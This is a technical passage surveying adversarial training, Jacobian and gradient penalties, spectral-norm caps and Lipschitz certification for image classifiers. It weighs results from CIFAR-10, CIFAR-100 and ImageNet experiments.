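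$$\delta\leftarrow\epsilon\,\frac{J^\top J\delta}{\|J^\top J\delta\|_2},$$

which is power iteration with vectors of length $\epsilon$ instead of 1.

For example, let $J$ be the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and let $\epsilon=0.1$. The perturbation (0.1, 0) changes the logits by (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5. The gradient of this distance with respect to the perturbation is (5, 4), and scaling it to length $\epsilon$ gives the next perturbation, about (0.078, 0.062), which moves the logits by 0.667. One more step moves them by 0.6708, which matches $\epsilon$ times the spectral norm of $J$ to four decimal places.

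The training objective in the theorem is the clean loss plus $\lambda$ times the attack's maximum. In the linear ball that maximum is $\epsilon\|J(x)\|$, so training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\epsilon\,\|J(x)\|\big].$$

Roth and colleagues prove the same result for any combination of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms on the inputs and the logits. For an ℓ∞ attack, each step sets every entry of $\delta$ to $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, according to the sign of the matching gradient entry.

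Both procedures that the theorem equates can miss the true maximum. With the same $J$ and an ℓ∞ limit of $\epsilon$, a perturbation can move the logits by at most $9.49\epsilon$ in ℓ2, which $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ achieves. But an attack that reaches $(\epsilon,-\epsilon)$ stays there, because the gradient at that point has the same signs as the perturbation, although the logits have moved by only $3.16\epsilon$. About 10% of random starting points lead to this outcome. Computing the ℓ∞-to-ℓ2 operator norm exactly is NP-hard for large matrices.

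### How far the equivalence extends

Ordinary adversarial training differs from the version in the theorem in its step size, loss and radius. The step size seems to matter least. When Roth and colleagues increased it, robust accuracy rose at first and then stayed level, even at very large step sizes.

The direction of the attack depends on the loss. Adversarial training normally uses cross-entropy on the attacked image, so the attack is the change that most reduces the probability of the correct class. Suppose $J$ belongs to a two-class network and the first class is correct. Per unit of distance, the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ moves the logits by 6.71 but lowers the correct class's lead by only 4.24. The direction $(1,5)/\sqrt{26}$ lowers the lead by 5.10, which is the maximum. In a linear region with two classes, the cross-entropy gradient always points in this direction, so repeating the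 step does not perform power iteration. With more classes, the direction depends on the current probabilities. The theorem does not cover cross-entropy, although the two methods remain similar in practice.

An attack of the usual radius also moves the input across many linear regions. Roth and colleagues measured how far the output of a CIFAR-10 network differs from the linear prediction given by its Jacobian. For adversarially trained networks, this prediction stayed accurate up to the training radius, while ordinary networks were much less linear. Adversarial training therefore approximately produces the linearity that the theorem assumes. It enlarged the linear regions around real images but had no visible effect at random points of the input space.

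In the same experiments, Roth and colleagues compared adversarial training with two penalties, whose strengths they chose to give similar clean accuracy. A seven-layer convolutional network reached a clean accuracy of 83.6% with ℓ2 adversarial training, 84.6% with a penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm and 81.5% with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the norms of the individual layers. Under ten-step PGD, the first two networks were about equally robust, while the third was barely more robust than a network trained normally. The layer penalty also hardly reduced the Jacobian's singular values.

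The match between the first two is weaker evidence than it seems. Roth and colleagues preferred a version of the Jacobian penalty that compares the logits at $x$ with those at $x+\epsilon v$, where $v$ comes from power iteration, and their listed settings set $\epsilon$ to the attack radius. Training with this penalty therefore already uses perturbed images. Roth and colleagues also did not test the networks with AutoAttack.

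Roth and colleagues argue that penalties on the loss gradient protect poorly against iterative attacks because the penalties amount to a single step of power iteration. This is doubtful as a general rule, since the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came close to adversarial training in robustness to AutoAttack.

### Average and largest gradients

The objective in the theorem averages the Jacobian norm over the training images, whereas a Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all inputs. Finlay and colleagues draw the same distinction for the loss gradient. A small one-step attack raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times a norm of the gradient, so one-step adversarial training penalises the average gradient norm, while Lipschitz regularisation penalises the largest. They call the first penalty total variation regularisation, after a method from image processing.

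Suppose four images have gradient norms of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Halving the first three lowers the average from 2 to 1.625 but leaves the maximum at 5. Reducing the last one to 4 lowers the average less, to 1.75, but also lowers the maximum to 4.

Finlay and colleagues tried both penalties on CIFAR-10 with a ResNeXt, a type of residual network. In the table, the median distance is the ℓ2 size at which attacks succeed on half the test images, and the gradient columns give ℓ2 norms on the test set.

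| Training | Clean error | Median distance | Average gradient | Largest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1% | 0.09 | 1.90 | 85.2 |
| One-step adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 3.9% | 0.19 | 1.10 | 35.8 |
| Penalty on the average | 3.6% | 0.30 | 0.59 | 32.1 |
| Penalties on the average and the largest | 4.1% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 4.1 |
| The same, both ten times stronger | 6.0% | 0.52 | 1.02 | 18.5 |

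Adding the penalty on the largest gradient cut that gradient almost eightfold but hardly changed the median distance. The error at a radius of 0.1 fell only from 13.5% to 12.5%. On CIFAR-100, adding the penalty lowered that error from 53.8% to 46.8%, but it also lowered the average gradient by a quarter, so the benefit may not have come from reducing the largest gradient.

Neither penalty was a substitute for training on multi-step attacks at a larger radius. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the best of these networks misclassified 91.6% of the images, compared with 54.2% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

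### What a global penalty can add

Adversarial training controls the network's slope only around the training images, while a bound on the layer norms also holds for test images. The drawback, as with penalties used alone, is that the bound also restricts the network in regions that contain no images.

Finlay and colleagues prove that controlling the slope everywhere helps a classifier generalise. They consider functions that minimise the training loss plus $\lambda$ times the true Lipschitz constant. As the number $n$ of training images grows, the learned function converges on the data to the one that the full distribution would give. The rate does not depend on the number of layers, but it is extremely slow. If the images occupy an $m$-dimensional surface, the bound on the average squared difference between the two functions shrinks as

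$$\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{1/(m+2)}.$$

Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of $m=40$ for ImageNet. With that value, halving this bound would take at least $2^{42}$ (about four trillion) times as many images.

A more practical aim is to reduce the robust generalisation gap. Farnia and colleagues derived PAC-Bayes bounds that grow with the layers' spectral norms, so they limited those norms during adversarial training.

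### Spectral normalisation with small networks

Farnia and colleagues replace each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\frac{W}{\max(1,\ \|W\|/\beta)},$$

which caps its spectral norm at $\beta$ and leaves matrices with smaller norms unchanged. They chose $\beta$ from a few values using 500 held-out images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the kind of attack used in training. The one-step and ℓ2 PGD perturbations have 5% of the length of an average image, and the third attack has a penalty on its size instead of a fixed limit.

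| Network and attack | Training, no cap | Test, no cap | Training, with cap | Test, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one-step ℓ2 | 98% | 54% | 93% | 63% |
| AlexNet, PGD ℓ2 | 99% | 50% | 92% | 62% |
| AlexNet, penalised size | 100% | 61% | 76% | 65% |
| ResNet, PGD ℓ2 | 99% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| ResNet, PGD ℓ∞ | 98% | 44% | 72% | 53% |

Farnia and colleagues give the three AlexNet gains as 9, 11 and 4 points, although the rounded figures in the table make the second gain 12. Across all 32 combinations of dataset, network and attack they tested, test accuracy rose in 27 and was unchanged to the nearest point in the other five. The absence of losses is weak evidence that the cap does no harm, because they could choose to leave it out using the held-out images.

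For AlexNet under ℓ2 PGD, the cap reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 49 points to 30, mostly because test accuracy rose. For ResNet under ℓ∞ PGD, the gap fell by 35 points, but 26 of those points came from lower training accuracy.

The networks without a cap had no other regularisation, so they were easy to improve. Farnia and colleagues compared alternatives on AlexNet under ℓ2 PGD, and validation accuracy was 48% with no regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the cap. The cap's advantage was 12 points over no regularisation but 5 over weight decay.

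The norm cap has to apply to the whole convolution. When Farnia and colleagues normalised only the small filters, to a norm of 1.6, the two convolutional layers had norms of 7.72 and 7.45, and validation accuracy was only 55%. Computing the norms of the whole convolutions made PGD training of AlexNet take about 5% longer.

### Larger networks and stronger attacks

In *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021) added a penalty on the layer norms to adversarial training of a 28-layer Wide ResNet. The penalty is the sum of the logarithms of the estimated norms, which equals the logarithm of their product. They trained the network against ten-step ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255. They tested it against PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts, and against the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong optimisation-based method, with an ℓ2 limit.

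| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.4% | 42.6% | 33.4% |
| | Adversarial, with penalty | 80.8% | 45.7% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 59.1% | 19.9% | 18.3% |
| | Adversarial, with penalty | 55.2% | 21.5% | 22.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD by 3.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. It raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, which was not used in training, by 10.4 points. A likely reason is that spectral norms limit the ℓ2 slope directly. On ImageNet, with a 101-layer ResNet, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 50.9% to 51.9%, but raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 only from 11.8% to 12.3%.

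Early stopping may provide some of the CIFAR gain without a norm penalty. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, and Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that early stopping could match the gains of almost all then-recent refinements of adversarial training. Araujo and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and do not report a comparison with early stopping.

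*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) penalises correlations between weights instead of the size of the layer norms. The method comes from a PAC-Bayes bound that allows the noise in different weights to be correlated. It estimates these correlations from the activations entering the last layer and adds about 20% to training time. The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

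| Penalty weight | Clean | PGD, training | PGD, test | Gap | AutoAttack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 62.3% | 52.8% | 9.6 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 83.2% | 62.0% | 53.8% | 8.2 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 61.5% | 55.1% | 6.4 | 48.3% |
| 0.3 | 82.9% | 59.4% | 54.2% | 5.1 | 46.5% |

With a penalty weight of 0.3, the gap is almost half its original size. Accuracy is 1.5 points higher than without the penalty under PGD but 0.6 points lower under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have made the penalty look helpful at this weight. Neither Farnia nor Araujo and colleagues used AutoAttack, so their gains could shrink in the same way.

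Jin and colleagues also added the penalty to stronger training methods. On a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES and small adversarial changes to the weights, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.1% under PGD but fell from 56.2% to 55.9% under AutoAttack. Two vision transformers gained 0.6 and 1.1 points under AutoAttack. The largest gain on CIFAR-10, from 50.8% to 53.2%, came with a method designed to balance clean and robust accuracy.

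### Records from data and scale

Much larger gains have come from more data and larger networks. In the results that Jin and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wide ResNets trained without generated images mostly reach 51% to 57% accuracy under AutoAttack. A smaller Wide ResNet trained with a million images from a diffusion model reaches 61.0%. Fine-tuning that network with S2O for five epochs gave 61.4%, a difference of 40 test images, some of which could come from the extra training.

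Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record for robust accuracy to 74%, the figure Brau and colleagues still cited in 2026. Bartoldson's team fitted scaling laws that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of training data. The laws predict that accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. The team estimates that people would also reach only about 90% on the perturbed images, because some perturbations within the limit change what the image appears to show.

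None of the norm-penalty experiments above used a network with robust accuracy near this record, so it is unclear whether a penalty would still help at that level. Larger training sets already reduce overfitting, which would leave less for the penalty to correct. At this radius, adversarial training also reaches much higher robust accuracy than certified methods guarantee; SortNet's CRA is 40.4%.

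### When the penalty is too strong

A tight Lipschitz bound can prevent a network from fitting even its training images. In a two-class network with Lipschitz constant $L$, the margins of two images of different classes at distance $D$ add up to at most $\sqrt2LD$, as before. An attacker can move each image a distance $\epsilon$ towards the other, so the average of the two margins under attack is at most

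$$\frac{L(D-2\epsilon)}{\sqrt2}.$$

With $D=5$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and $L=1$, the average margin is at most 2.83 and the average cross-entropy is at least 0.06. With $L=0.1$, the margin is at most 0.28 and the cross-entropy is at least 0.56, close to the 0.69 of a random guess.

The network could still classify both images correctly, but with logits this small, cross-entropy favours a high average margin over accuracy on difficult images. A larger attack radius further reduces the margins the network can achieve, so the best penalty weight depends on the radius.

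Some loss of training accuracy can be worthwhile. In the ℓ∞ experiment, ResNet's robust training accuracy fell by 26 points under the cap, but its test accuracy rose by 9. The penalty is too strong once it also lowers robust accuracy on new images. Researchers therefore need to choose its weight by measuring robust accuracy on held-out images under a strong attack, since the gap between training and test accuracy keeps shrinking even when the penalty is too strong.

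### Why certified networks train on margins

The networks with the highest certified accuracy limit their Lipschitz constant $L$ but usually train with margin losses instead of PGD. A margin loss can directly subtract $\sqrt2L\epsilon$, the largest possible drop in the margin under a perturbation of size $\epsilon$, while ten-step PGD needs ten additional forward and backward passes per update to search for adversarial examples.

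Training with PGD also has a different target from training for a certificate. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of 0.15 at some image, and the margin falls by at most 0.5 per unit of distance nearby. An attack of size 36/255 fails because it leaves a margin of at least 0.08, but a certificate at that radius requires a clean margin of 0.20. Adversarial training computes its loss from the margin under attack, which is already positive. Subtracting the required 0.20 from the clean margin gives −0.05, and a hinge loss on that difference would continue to increase the margin until the image is certified.

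If the margin falls at the maximum rate of $\sqrt2$, the attack and the formula give the same result, so the search adds nothing. Orthogonal layers and activations such as MaxMin bring networks closer to this case.

### Which combinations give certificates

Adversarial training can increase the margin but does not provide the upper bound $L$ that a Lipschitz certificate needs. For a small network, LipSDP can compute such a bound after training. Randomised smoothing can also certify the majority vote of an adversarially trained network over noisy copies of the input.

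Capping the spectral norms directly bounds the network's Lipschitz constant $L$. If each of $N$ linear layers has norm at most $\beta$ and all other operations are 1-Lipschitz, then $L\le\beta^N$. With $\beta=1.6$, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 2.1 for five layers and 22 for ten. An adversarially trained network with a cap of 1 is therefore much easier to certify than one with a slightly looser cap, although its margins may be small. Farnia and colleagues run only one step of power iteration per update, so the norms also need to be recalculated after training.

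A penalty on the layer norms sets no limit in advance, but the product bound can still be calculated after training. The norm estimates used during training may be too low to guarantee that bound. Araujo and colleagues evaluate each filter on a grid of ten by ten frequencies, and their estimates averaged 1–2% below the true norms. Guaranteeing an upper bound for a 3 × 3 filter from that grid requires multiplying the estimate by 1.25, which over 28 such layers would raise the product bound by a factor of about 500. Using 1,000 frequencies in each direction for the final calculation would reduce the total correction to about 6%.

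Jacobian penalties control the slope at individual images, so a certificate also needs a bound on the slope throughout the ball around each one. S2O also needs a separate certification method, because weak correlations between weights do not limit how far the logits can move.
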